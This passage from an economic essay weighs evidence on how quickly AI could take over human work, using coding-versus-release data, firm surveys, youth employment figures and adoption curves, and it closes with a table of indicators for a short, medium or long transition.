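Early evidence on output comes mostly from programming, where people use AI heavily. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

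The bottleneck argument can account for a gap of this size. Suppose writing code takes a share *a* of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by 30% if

1 / (1 − a + a/2.8) = 1.3

which gives a ≈ 0.36. With that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval, would set the pace. This is only a rough illustration, since 180% is the largest effect the study found, and some of the extra code may simply be worth less.

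Large firms show a similar pattern. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, though the effect may have grown at firms that already had one. Profit is also a poor measure of output, because when every competitor cuts its costs, customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices.

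Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If productivity means output per worker, these forecasts imply about 0.6% fewer workers than there would be without AI.

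Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, find a larger effect on 22- to 25-year-olds, whose employment in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. Firms may be using AI for work they used to give to beginners, or hiring fewer people because they expect to do so soon. Neither explanation shows what would happen to experienced staff once AI could do their whole job. In Korinek and Suh's task model, wages can rise until machines do most tasks and then collapse, so a calm labour market now is as consistent with a short transition as with a long one.

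### Partial and complete substitutes

The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to US Census figures discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At a steady six points a year, the share would reach 90% in about 11 years. On an S-shaped curve with the same recent growth, it would take about nine. Both estimates are for when most firms would use AI for something, not for when machines would do most of the work.

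Adoption could speed up sharply once AI can do a whole job, so these figures don't directly show how long it will take. A firm that uses AI for half of an employee's tasks still has to pay the employee, check the AI's work and reorganize around both. Suppose the employee costs $50 an hour and AI can do the same work for $3. Automating half the job saves at most $23.50 an hour, and only if the firm can use the freed time. Automating the whole job saves $47 an hour, and the firm no longer has to divide the work between a person and a machine.

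Driverless taxis suggest how this might work, since each one replaces a driver entirely. The superforecaster's ride-hailing forecast implies that the odds of a ride being driverless will grow about twice as fast each year as the odds of a firm using AI have grown recently. But this compares a forecast with a measurement. Complete substitutes also face obstacles that assistants don't, including licensing, liability and opposition from the people they would replace. Driverless cars also took many years of testing.

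Slow adoption of today's AI is therefore weak evidence that complete substitutes would also spread slowly. The evidence would be much stronger if firms kept people in jobs for years after it was clear that machines could do the whole job reliably and cheaply.

### Indicators to watch

In the table, the transition starts when AI can do all AI research and ends when machines do nine-tenths of the work people do now. A short transition takes less than ten years, a medium one ten to thirty, and a long one more than thirty. The cut-offs are rough judgements. The indicators that should move first are at the top.

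The rows could show different speeds of progress. For example, fast progress in the top rows and slow progress in robotics would suggest that superintelligence will arrive within a few years but that machines will need much longer to take over physical work.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Favours short | Favours medium | Favours long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on well-specified tests, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times as fast at Anthropic | 4 times or more by 2028 | Stays at 2 to 3 times | Falls back towards the old rate |
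| Extra research effort per index point | About 9%, very uncertain | Well above 15% and rising | Close to 15% | Stays below 10% |
| Length of real company tasks that AI can complete | Growing more slowly than test results suggest | Catches up with tests | Stays a few years behind | Falls further behind |
| Robots doing unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar places | Rare; laundry is a partial exception | Common by 2030 | Common by 2040 | Still rare in 2040 |
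| Humanoid robots made per year | About 16,000 in 2025 | Millions by 2030, still doubling yearly | Millions by the late 2030s | Under a million in 2040 |
| Software releases, compared with coding activity | Up 30%, against as much as 180% | Releases catch up within a few years | Gap narrows slowly | Gap persists |
| Time from AI reliably doing a whole job to employers replacing most of the people in it | Too few cases to measure | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
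| Employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs | No widespread displacement | Falls sharply by the early 2030s | Falls gradually from the 2030s | Little change by 2050 |
| Growth of American output | About 2% a year | Above 5% by 2035 | Above 5% by 2050 | Still 2–3% in 2050 |
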